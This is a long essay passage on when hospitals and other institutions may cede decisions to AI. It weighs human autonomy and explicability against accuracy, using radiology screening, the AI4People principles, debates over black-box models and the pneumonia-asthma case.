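# Ceding Decisions to Machines: Human Autonomy, Explicability and Effectiveness

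## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Hospitals, armies and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make, or help make, decisions that trained people used to make alone. Ethicists disagree about when it is right to cede such a decision to a machine, but they often appeal to the principles of autonomy and explicability. Autonomy means that people keep the power to decide. Explicability, a term from the AI4People ethics framework of 2018, means that people can understand how a machine reaches its decisions and that someone is accountable for them. Either principle can conflict with effectiveness when the machine decides better or faster than the person it would replace.

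A hospital might buy a system that reads breast scans for signs of cancer more accurately than the hospital's radiologists do, but neither the radiologists nor the engineers who built the system can tell why it flags one scan and clears another. The hospital could let the system read the scans alone, let it read them subject to a radiologist's veto, or leave the reading to the radiologists.

The case is invented, but hospital managers are arguing over a similar one. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a forum that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed. He would have AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego,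 replied that AI-only reading would immediately lead to harm and deaths. For now American physicians still make the diagnoses, and AI mostly helps them decide which scans are urgent, improve images and summarise reports (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

### Decision support, automated decisions and the loop

A machine gives decision support when it makes a recommendation that a person may accept or reject. It makes an automated decision when its output takes effect without a person judging the individual case. NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* describes an example of decision support at Kettering General Hospital in England, where AI analyses scans for possible lung cancer and the radiology team then assesses whether to investigate further. ChestLink, a program cleared in the European Union in 2022, sends out reports by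 itself on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and passes the rest to a radiologist, according to The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. One machine can therefore automate the decision for some patients and support it for others. Katz's plan for mammograms would also combine the two.

Another common set of terms describes a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information and acts on it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined these terms for armed robots. A robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. One with a human on the loop acts under an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without any human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) still uses much the same terms for the American military, but acknowledges that they are a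 simplification.

In the hospital, a radiologist is a human in the loop if she must approve each report before it takes effect. She is a human on the loop if reports go out automatically while she monitors them and can step in. She overrides the machine when she replaces its decision with another.

Definitions of "human in the loop" vary, and the variation matters for policy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, which includes a radiologist whose approval is not required. The European Union's 2019 guidelines use it for a person's capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which is often neither possible nor necessarily desirable, as Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* notes. The guidelines also name two other approaches to oversight, "human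 on the loop" and "human in command", the second of which gives a person ultimate authority over the system.

The hospital's veto option therefore stays vague until someone specifies how it works. A radiologist is in the loop if she must sign every report, and on the loop if she can recall a report after it has been sent. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited, and a radiologist with two seconds for each scan would provide similarly limited supervision. Her purpose also matters. Crootof and colleagues list several roles for the human, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting dignity and carrying accountability. A radiologist who corrects few errors might still be worth keeping as the person accountable for the result.

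### Black boxes and explanations

The system in the case is a black box, which means that people cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, even if they can measure its accuracy. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) gives two reasons for this. The largest models have up to a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they perform far too many calculations for anyone to follow, and the individual calculations have no meaning that a person would readily grasp.

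An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. For example, a scoring sheet might give two points for a lump with a ragged edge and one for age over sixty, and every woman with three points would be sent for a biopsy. It might be a poor test, but a radiologist could redo the sum by hand and see which items added to the score.

Engineers often leave the black box unchanged and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation. A heatmap, for instance, colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the result. Buijsman accepts that heatmaps correctly represent part of a model's behaviour, but they show only which parts of the image affected the output, not why. A person who sees a shovel highlighted will assume the model recognised a shovel, when it may have responded to a colour or a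 shape. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output, and it too covers only a small part of the calculation.

Some explanations do not match the system's actual calculation at all. This risk is clearest when a system writes its own explanation. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes a Stanford study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which AI models answered questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images. The highest-scoring models wrote elaborate explanations of supposed findings. The study tested general-purpose models, so the result does not carry over directly to a specialised mammogram reader, but it does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a system reached its answer.

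### What "more accurate" means

Suppose 1,010 women are screened, of whom 10 have cancer and 1,000 do not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. The figures below are invented. The last row shows the results if the hospital told every woman she was well without looking at any scans.

| Reader | Cancers found, of 10 | Healthy women cleared, of 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
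|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 9 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Radiologists | 8 | 850 | 80% | 85% |
| Nobody (all cleared) | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

Telling every woman that she does not have the disease gives the right answer for 99% of them, while the machine is right for 90%. The percentage of correct answers alone is therefore close to useless for a rare disease, so a hospital needs both measures.

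David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, told Katz's forum that a negative result from his network's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk, as Radiology Business reported. This figure is the share of negative results that are wrong, which is different from both sensitivity and specificity. In the table, the machine's negatives are wrong about 11 times in 10,000, and a policy of clearing everyone would be wrong about 99 times in 10,000, so Lubarsky's figure means little unless we know how many of his patients had cancer. It also leaves out the healthy women whom the system recalls.

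The table also shows a limit of having radiologists check only the scans the machine flags. They would check 109 scans, 100 of them from healthy women, and could spare many of those women further tests. But they could not help the one woman whose cancer the machine missed, because her scan would be among the 901 they don't check.

The invented machine does better on both measures, but real comparisons are often less clear-cut. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found that which reader does better varies with the task. In breast screening, AI has tended towards higher sensitivity and slightly lower specificity, according to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging. Someone then has to decide how many healthy women the hospital may recall to find one more cancer, which is a value judgement within what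 looks like a purely technical comparison.

All such numbers depend on validation, which means testing a system's decisions against known outcomes in cases its developers did not use to train it. A system that succeeds at one hospital may not succeed at another. According to The Verge, two American radiology societies objected in 2020 that AI programs often did worse on patients from outside the settings where they were developed. External validation addresses this problem by testing a system on patients from elsewhere.

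*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, for example, compares all three of the hospital's options. In intussusception, which mostly affects young children, one stretch of bowel slides into the next. On past X-rays, the machine alone had a sensitivity of 81.7%, against 49.7% for three radiologists working alone. With the machine's help, the radiologists' sensitivity was still only 47.6%, but their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, above the machine's 81.7%. The machine alone therefore missed the fewest sick children, while the radiologists using it raised the fewest false alarms, though three readers are too few to generalise from.

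### Speed, cost and access

Effectiveness covers speed, cost and access as well as accuracy. At Kettering the gain is partly speed. According to NDTV, a radiographer there told the BBC that a patient could leave with both an X-ray and a follow-up CT scan done and reported, steps that might otherwise be days apart. Aidoc (2026), which sells radiology software and so has an interest, cites research by the Neiman Health Policy Institute in which the time taken to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. A radiologist's veto uses up some of the time that the machine saves. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) favour human review but acknowledge in *AI and Human Oversight* that it can delay urgent medical decisions.

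Savings are harder to estimate. Katz expects "major savings" from machine first reads. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, answered that radiology labour makes up less than 1% of its $9.2 billion budget, as AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported. Replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the machines, and the department faces a projected deficit of $1.2 billion. His figures cover one publicly funded system with largely fixed revenue, and a hospital that buys expensive readings from outside might save more.

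Wider access to screening can conflict with accuracy. Katz sees AI as a way to screen more women, and the head of a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins told the same forum that it would be "a game-changer". A machine that found 7 in 10 cancers would find more in total than radiologists who find 8 in 10, if it let the hospital screen twice as many women. The same machine might also give a wealthy hospital an excuse to offer a worse reading for less money, which is close to what Suhail fears.

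### Whose autonomy

Autonomy is a person's capacity and right to make the decisions that shape their life. When a hospital makes a decision about a scan, the doctor who decides, the patient affected and the public that sets the rules can all claim autonomy, and official texts tend not to distinguish their claims. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes a 2019 sentence in which the European Union's expert group on AI wrote that AI should support "the user's agency", foster fundamental rights and enable a democratic society. In the hospital, the user is the radiologist, the rights at stake are mainly the patient's, and the democratic society is the wider public.

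The Ghana Association of Radiologists made the professional's claim when it warned diagnostic centres to stop issuing AI reports that no licensed doctor had authorised. NewsGhana's *Ghana Radiologists Reject Unsupervised AI Imaging Reports* says the association cited patient safety and legal risk. Requiring a doctor's authorisation also keeps the decision with the profession.

Giving the radiologist a veto does not give the patient a say. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* points out that the people who understand and have access to automated systems are a narrow group and may not represent those affected. One patient may want the machine alone because it misses fewer cancers, while another may want a human reader even if that means a higher chance of a missed cancer, and the hospital decides for both unless it asks them. The public has its say through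 law. Katz needs a change in New York's regulations before AI can read scans without a radiologist, so the state can forbid an arrangement that a hospital and its patients would both accept.

### Four views and what divides them

On one view, people may hand a decision to a machine if they choose to and can take the decision back. The hospital could then let the system read scans alone, as long as the hospital could still return them to its radiologists.

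People who think proven accuracy is enough argue that a hospital with a well-validated system should use it, even if it is a black box. They say that insisting on an explanation harms the patients whom the explanation was meant to serve if doing so means missing cancers.

Others hold that whoever makes a decision about a person owes her reasons, so that she can understand the decision, challenge it or plan around it. A machine's good record over thousands of scans does not explain why it flagged one particular woman's scan.

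The most restrictive view reserves some decisions for people, no matter how accurate the machine is or how good its explanations are. Someone who holds this view can still let a machine determine whether a tumour is present, as long as people decide what to do about it.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Studies can test whether the machine reads scans better than radiologists on this hospital's own patients, and whether a human veto corrects more errors than it adds, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. They can also test whether an interpretable model must be less accurate, whether explanations help anyone catch mistakes, and whether radiologists who stop reading scans lose the skill, leaving the hospital unable to take the decision back. But two people could agree on all of these facts and still choose differently for the hospital.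 They might disagree about how many more missed cancers to accept in exchange for a machine that can give reasons, about whether the doctor, the patient or the public should have the last word, or about whether there must always be a person who bears responsibility when the machine is wrong.

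## Delegation that people can take back: the AI4People principles

AI4People was a European initiative that began in February 2018, when a committee of twelve experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi set out to find principles and policies for a "Good AI Society". Many organisations had already published ethical principles for AI, so the committee combined existing lists instead of writing a new one. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) drew on six documents containing a total of 47 principles. They came from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, a forum at the University of Montreal, the engineers' association IEEE, an ethics group that advises the European Commission, a committee of the British House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, researchers and civil society groups.

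The committee compared the 47 principles with four that are standard in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Most of the material fitted these four. For instance, calls for AI to serve "well-being" or the "common good" went under beneficence, and warnings about privacy under non-maleficence.

The committee's sorting hid some differences between principles. Its autonomy category includes both an Asilomar principle that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and the House of Lords committee's demand that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. A commander who deliberately let a weapon choose its own targets could satisfy the Asilomar principle but would break the Lords' rule.

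The organisations that agreed were also fairly similar. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) looked for recent documents about AI and society as a whole, from reputable bodies of at least national scope. They acknowledge that all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and often use similar terms to mean different things.

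Floridi and his colleagues thought the four medical principles were incomplete for AI. With AI, it is less clear than in a clinic who is the doctor and who is the patient, and a small number of developers are changing the lives of almost everyone else. The committee found that all six documents called for people to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, under names such as transparency, accountability and intelligibility. It combined these demands into a fifth principle, explicability.

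### The decide-to-delegate rule

In medical ethics, autonomy is a patient's right to decide which treatment she receives. She usually loses it against her will, for example when illness leaves her unable to decide. Floridi and colleagues point out that people who adopt AI give up some of their decisions willingly. A principle of autonomy for AI therefore has to cover delegating decisions as well as making them.

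Their answer is a rule they call "decide-to-delegate". People should always keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They may cede a decision when "overriding reasons, such as efficacy", outweigh the loss of control. They should also be able, at least "in principle", to override anything they have delegated and decide for themselves again.

The AI4People example is a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft. While the autopilot is on, the machine makes the adjustments and the pilot supervises as a human on the loop. She keeps her authority over the flight because she chose to hand over the task and can take it back.

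Explicability is supposed to make the choice an informed one. Floridi and colleagues argue that people cannot sensibly make the "decision about who should decide" unless they know how the machine would act in their place, but they do not specify what sort of knowledge this requires. A hospital manager could learn the machine's sensitivity and specificity from validation without knowing how it reads a scan. In one sense she would know how the machine acts, which suggests that a black box with a good record might meet the requirement.

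Knowing how the machine works becomes more useful when conditions change. Suppose the system had learned to rely on a faint mark that one brand of scanner leaves on its images. If the hospital then bought different scanners, the system's record would be a poor guide to its performance, and a manager who knew only that record would have no warning. Floridi and Cowls want AI to be intelligible both to experts, such as engineers, and to non-experts, such as patients. But an explanation that helps an engineer find the scanner problem may mean nothing to the woman whose scan the machine read, so she needs a different one.

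### The case for the rule

Under this rule, handing over a decision can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Floridi and colleagues deny that people must lose agency whenever machines gain it. They liken AI that steers people towards goals they have chosen to an alarm clock, or to a dieter's decision not to buy chocolate. In each case a person limits what she will do later to reach a goal she has now. A woman who asks for the machine to read her mammogram because it misses fewer cancers is in a similar position. A law that forbade this to preserve human control would take a choice away from her.

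The committee also warns that fear or misconceived regulation could lead society to underuse AI and lose its benefits, and compares this to the public backlash against genetically modified crops. In the invented screening figures, keeping the radiologists instead of the machine would mean one more missed cancer and fifty more false alarms for every 1,010 women. A hospital would therefore have to justify refusing the machine as well as adopting it.

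Reversibility makes it safer to try a machine whose long-term performance is uncertain. If the hospital hands over its scans in January and finds in June that the machine does badly on younger women, it can take the work back. The rule also allows outright bans, since people may decide never to delegate some things. Floridi and colleagues recommend that governments, industry and civil society work out, with public participation, which tasks should not be delegated to AI.

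This means that enthusiasts for automation and people who want to automate almost nothing can both accept the rule, as long as they think the choice belongs to people. For the same reason, the rule will not settle much of their disagreement about how much to automate.

### What the rule leaves open

The rule sets no threshold for efficacy. Reasons for delegating must be "overriding", which only means they must outweigh the loss of control, and the committee gives no way to compare the two. One extra cancer found among 1,010 women might be enough, or the hospital might want three. The answer could also depend on whether the hospital compares the machine with its average radiologist, its best one, or radiologists who use the machine as decision support. The phrase "such as efficacy" also allows other reasons, and a hospital manager could claim that saving money is one of them without contradicting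 the rule's wording.

Floridi and colleagues say that human choice has intrinsic value, "at least for significant decisions". But a decision's significance is of limited help in judging whether to delegate it, because it strengthens the case for both human control and accuracy. A cancer diagnosis is significant, so the patient has a strong interest in human control over it, but also in getting the most accurate diagnosis available.

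It is also unclear who the "humans" in the rule are. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) distinguishes between those who develop a system, those who decide to adopt it, those who use it, those affected by its decisions and those who regulate it. In the hospital these are the software company, the managers, the radiologists, the women who come for screening and the state. The managers may cede the decision willingly while the radiologists object and the women never hear about it. In that case humans have decided to delegate and can take the decision back, but the women whose health is at stake have no say in either.

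The autopilot example makes this problem easy to miss, because the pilot hands over the task herself, can take it back and will share the consequences if the aircraft crashes. Her passengers also bear the risk but cannot switch the autopilot off, and a woman at a screening clinic is more like them than like the pilot.

Floridi and colleagues recognise that the capacity to delegate is unequal across society, and they address this under the principle of justice. They recommend that people be able to get a clear explanation of an AI system's decision and redress for harm, perhaps through an AI ombudsperson. These measures could help a woman after the machine had missed her cancer, but they would not give her a say in whether it read her scan. The hospital could interpret the rule more strictly and ask each woman for her consent, but it would then have to keep enough radiologists for everyone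 who refused.

The requirement that people can override a delegation is also ambiguous, because it could apply to the practice as a whole or to each decision. The hospital could stop using the machine next month, which would satisfy the requirement for the practice but would not help a woman whom the machine wrongly cleared a year ago. Protecting her would have required someone able to catch and replace that decision before her cancer grew.

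The words "in principle" weaken the requirement further. A hospital that has dismissed all its radiologists could in principle hire new ones, even if none were available for years. The pilot's override is a stronger safeguard because she has a working switch, knows how to fly and usually has time to act. Floridi and colleagues name diagnosis and aviation as fields in which deskilling could leave society dangerously exposed if AI failed, but they do not make keeping the skill a condition of delegating the task. Whether people can still take a decision back after years of delegation is an empirical question.

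### When principles conflict

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that gaps of this sort are a general weakness of ethics by principle. He notes that at least 84 initiatives had issued statements on AI ethics by then, and he thinks they could agree largely because they used vague terms. People can reasonably understand "fairness" or "dignity" in conflicting ways, and the conflict appears only when someone has to apply the term. There is then no universally accepted ranking for deciding which principle should take priority.

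People who all accept the AI4People framework could still disagree about the hospital's decision. Beneficence favours the reader that finds the most cancers. Autonomy might favour a radiologist's veto or a patient's right to choose the machine. A manager could argue from justice for a cheaper reader that lets the hospital screen more women, while explicability counts against the black box.

Mittelstadt adds that general agreement on a principle does not extend to the specific rules drawn from it. Even if every organisation endorsed human autonomy, giving radiologists a veto would still need a separate argument. People have to interpret the principle for the technology and the setting, and justify each step of that interpretation.

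Medical ethics faces the same conflicts between principles, but Mittelstadt thinks doctors are better equipped to handle them. They share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put her interests first. They also have a long professional history, and institutions such as ethics committees, licensing boards and malpractice law turn principles into working rules and punish people who break them. AI developers mostly lack these safeguards, and their companies' main fiduciary duties are to shareholders. A written code is a poor substitute. Mittelstadt cites a study in which a leading computing association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis that found codes make a difference only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

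The contrast is less damaging for a hospital than for some other users of AI, because its radiologists still have their medical duties when they use a machine. The company that built the machine does not have the same duties, and a lender that uses AI to assess borrowers may not involve any comparable profession. Mittelstadt was also writing in 2019, when, as he notes, AI had no unified regulatory framework.

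Floridi and colleagues did not claim that principles were enough. Their twenty recommendations include a European oversight agency like the one for medicines, methods for auditing AI systems, and codes of conduct with certification for data and AI professions. Mittelstadt also wants institutions, including licences for developers of high-risk AI. His objection succeeds on the conflict between control and efficacy, because a new agency would face the same choice as the hospital and need a way to make it. He offers no formula either. He thinks that deep moral disagreement is a normal part of ethics and does not have to be "solved", so the hospital still needs a fair procedure for deciding and someone to answer for the result.

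### Is explicability a separate principle?

The committee's fifth principle, explicability, has caused its own dispute. Everyone involved agrees that explanations often matter, but they disagree about whether explicability matters morally in itself or only because it serves the other four principles.

Critics of the fifth principle take the second position. They define a moral principle as a basic norm from which people derive more specific demands, and they say explicability is one of those demands. A patient cannot give informed consent without relevant information, so respect for her autonomy already requires some explanation. Justice requires a hospital to treat similar patients alike, and the hospital may need to understand its AI system to check this. To avoid harm, it needs some understanding of how the system might fail. Floridi and colleagues appear to help the critics by introducing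 explicability as something that "complements" the other principles and makes them achievable.

To test this argument, suppose a black box sets the timing of traffic lights. It shortens journeys, harms nobody, treats all drivers fairly and takes away no choice that anyone cares about. If its opacity is still a reason to reject it, explicability matters in its own right. Many people would see no reason to reject it, which supports the critics. In practice, however, the city might struggle to show that the system was harmless and fair without knowing something about how it worked. The critics accept this and conclude that explicability is a requirement about knowledge, which people must often meet before they can tell whether they have satisfied the real principles.

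*Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* examines whether radiologists' associations refer to explicability or something similar in their positions on AI, and what reasons they give. It concludes that explicability may not need to be a separate principle as long as at least one of the existing four principles covers what people want from it.

Defenders of the fifth principle reply that the critics expect too much of a principle. In its early form, the four-principle approach to medical ethics offered mid-level principles, which people with different moral theories could accept and which were specific enough to guide a doctor. Explicability fits this description, because almost any moral theory will condemn a professional who relies on a tool that she knows she cannot understand. On this account, it does not matter that explicability serves the other principles. Bioethicists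 have discussed a similar supporting principle before, a proposed "mutuality principle" under which people should avoid conflicts among the basic values where they can.

Doctors often cannot explain their own judgements, which is a problem for defenders of explicability. If explicability is a principle of medical ethics, doctors would seem to violate it constantly. One reply is that a doctor's training and her profession's norms can make sense of her decision even when she cannot give her reasons, whereas a machine has no such background. This reply works better for general habits than for single cases. Knowing how radiologists train may explain why they recall many women with a certain kind of shadow, but not why one radiologist recalled a particular woman when a colleague would not have.

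Cheon proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. It applies when people use AI in morally significant situations, so it would cover a loan decision but not a program that plays Go. Cheon allows that accuracy can override it in medical diagnosis, where errors have severe consequences, and that speed can override it in an emergency. Privacy may also count against a full explanation, such as one that would reveal sensitive information about a job applicant.

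Cheon's proposal gives explicability the same standing as the four older principles, which ethicists usually treat as prima facie duties too. If explicability is only a means to other ends, as the critics hold, someone who objects to the black box must show that its opacity threatens a patient's autonomy, fair treatment or safety. If there is a prima facie duty to make systems explicable, the hospital must justify the opacity even before anyone has identified a harm. Either position could still lead the hospital to use the machine.

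Cheon thinks two groups are owed explanations. Doctors need them to decide whether to accept a machine's output and to take responsibility for it, and the people affected by the decision need them so that their trust is justified. Robbins, who objects to explicability as a general principle, would give explanations only to the system's users. Cheon thinks the affected people matter even when explicability is traded for something else, because the legitimacy of any trade-off depends on their acceptance or consent. A hospital that gave up explanations for accuracy would therefore need the agreement of the women it screens. The decide-to-delegate rule, as Floridi and colleagues wrote it, does not require that agreement.

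## The view that proven accuracy is enough

Cheon would let accuracy override the duty to explain. Others deny that there is such a duty for a well-tested medical system. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019, in reply to people who wanted doctors to use simpler and less accurate models because humans can follow them. His argument has five steps:

1. Medicine's theories about what causes disease and how treatments work are often incomplete, and some are false.
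2. Doctors therefore already rely on treatments and judgements that nobody can fully explain.
3. Where knowledge of causes is this poor, careful testing is a better guide to what helps patients than theory is.
4. A less accurate model harms patients, because it misses disease or sends healthy people for unnecessary tests.
5. A hospital should therefore not choose a simpler, less accurate model without concrete evidence that patients gain something to offset the harm. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice".

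London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer knows enough about loads and materials to calculate that a bridge will stand and explain why. Such knowledge is rare in medicine. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and that half of those that reach the last phase of trials before approval fail, even though researchers usually had a theory of why each should work.

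For the second step he points to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and to lithium, which they have used to stabilise mood for half a century and whose mechanism is still uncertain. He adds that doctors often cannot explain their own judgements either, for example when they adjust a treatment for a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trials. (How closely human judgement resembles a black box is partly a question for psychologists.)

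The third step rests on cases in which doctors harmed patients by acting on plausible but mistaken theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed they were wrong. Doctors also relied on a mistaken theory when they gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In both cases the doctors could have explained their decision to the patient, but the explanation would have been false.

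These examples show that trial results are better evidence than theories, but not that every accuracy figure is. Most figures for medical AI come from running a system on old scans, which is a much weaker test than a trial. London accepts this and wants trials on new patients before a system enters practice. His conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests, because his argument gives no reason to prefer a black box to an equally accurate interpretable model.

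### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a popular example on the other side. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

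The most accurate models were neural networks, which are black boxes. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

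The team was also testing a less accurate program that produced rules people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This looked absurd, because doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. But Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked the doctors, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. They probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and got help sooner.

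The danger was that a hospital might use the prediction to decide whom to send home. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 of every 50 pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, whereas 10 would have died at home. A model that puts their risk of death at 4% is correct as long as they receive intensive care. A hospital that sent all 50 home because of that figure would cause eight extra deaths. Testing the model on more of the hospital's past patients would not expose the problem, because those with asthma went to intensive care too.

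The researchers could have repaired the neural network's treatment of asthma, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using it because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home as well. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It contained the same asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one number.

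Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of interpretable model to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model sums separate risk scores for each factor, such as age or temperature, and for a few pairs of factors. A doctor can view each score as a graph and redraw it if it looks wrong. The model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. The model showed the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s, and they may have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

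Critics of black-box models concluded that a good score on test data does not make a model safe, and that people need to see what a model has learned before using it on patients.

London interprets the example differently. The model predicted who would die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and its rating of asthmatic patients was accurate for that purpose. A hospital could even have used it to find groups who were doing badly under normal care and might need more. The model could not predict who would be safe without treatment, because the data included too little about the treatment each patient had received. London argues that with fuller records, even a simple system would have identified asthmatics who do not receive intensive care as being at high risk. He recommends working out which decisions the data can support, validating the system for those decisions, and forbidding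 its use for others.

Caruana agrees with much of this. He says an insurer would be right to use the asthma pattern to estimate its future costs, but a hospital would be wrong to use it to decide whom to admit. He disagrees about the remedy because he thinks people must be able to see inside a model to judge whether it suits their purpose.

London's diagnosis seems right, but it does not explain how anyone would have discovered the mistake in time. The project planned a clinical trial, which London also recommends. But a trial of the neural network might have uncovered the problem only after some asthmatic patients had gone home and died, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk. Still, reading the rules did not catch everything. Caruana says the program produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers had nothing to object to. The asthma rule was also odd enough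 to stand out, and a harmful rule that sounded sensible might have got through. London adds that a readable model can encourage this sort of error, since people are tempted to treat its associations as causes.

### Reliability as the ground of trust

The philosopher Maya Krishnan supports London's side in *Against Interpretability*. She argues that "interpretability" has no settled meaning. Like the critics of explicability as a fifth principle, she also argues that people mostly want it as a means to other things, such as good grounds for believing a result or a way to detect discrimination. If they can get these another way, a system's opacity is not a problem in itself. A hospital worried about discrimination, for example, could compare the machine's error rates for different groups of women without knowing how it reads a scan.

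In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that an explanation alone does not entitle a doctor to believe a black box's result. A heatmap or other post hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm, and the doctor cannot see how that one works either. If she needed to see inside the first algorithm before believing its result, she would also need to see inside the second.

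This is a good objection to post hoc explanations. It has less force against an interpretable model, which needs no second algorithm.

Durán and Jongsma's alternative is "computational reliabilism", which holds that a person may believe a system's result if the system reliably produces trustworthy results. For example, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose a system calculates for her patient because the system's doses have been right most of the time. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) presents the position as an "externalist" theory of knowledge, in which the grounds for a belief can lie outside the workings of the algorithm.

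A good record is only part of the evidence for reliability. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that the results reflect core features of the model and are not an artefact of some simplification in it.
- Similar systems and methods have a history of success or failure.
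- Experts in the field have judged the system and its results to be sound.

They then add transparency as a further indicator, so they see some value in seeing inside a system but deny that it is sufficient.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Two cautious doctors might both believe the prediction but respond differently. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. The prediction's accuracy cannot settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma therefore want to keep humans in the loop. They think a proven record is enough for a doctor to rely on decision support, but does not justify handing the treatment decision to the machine.

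In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of this compelling but still saw reasons for fear. The first was this gap between grounds for belief and grounds for action. The gap is narrower in screening than in treatment, because once a hospital has decided how many false alarms it will accept, recalling a woman whose scan scores above the threshold takes little further judgement.

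The same year, in the journal *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should not require medical AI to come with explanations. In practice, such a rule would mean post hoc explanations, which may not match the system's real calculation. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors feel they understand the system when they don't. The rule could also keep the most accurate systems off the market if those were too complex to explain in this way.

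Babic, Gerke and colleagues wanted regulators to ask for more clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. At the time, the makers of most AI devices on the American market had only needed to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial. Babic, Gerke and colleagues compared a well-tested system to an approved drug. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the regulator approved it and that other experts scrutinise it.

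They make one large exception. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses AI to decide which patients get one, they think it should use an interpretable model, even if that model is somewhat less accurate. The patients are competing for treatment and have a claim to know the rules in advance. On this view, accuracy is enough when a hospital only needs to diagnose a patient, but not when it must also choose between patients.

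### Justification in place of explanation

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* article, later developed this into a more general position. It holds that people affected by an automated decision need a justification of it, which is different from an explanation of how the machine produced it.

They take the difference from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is whatever moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have caught an infection and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

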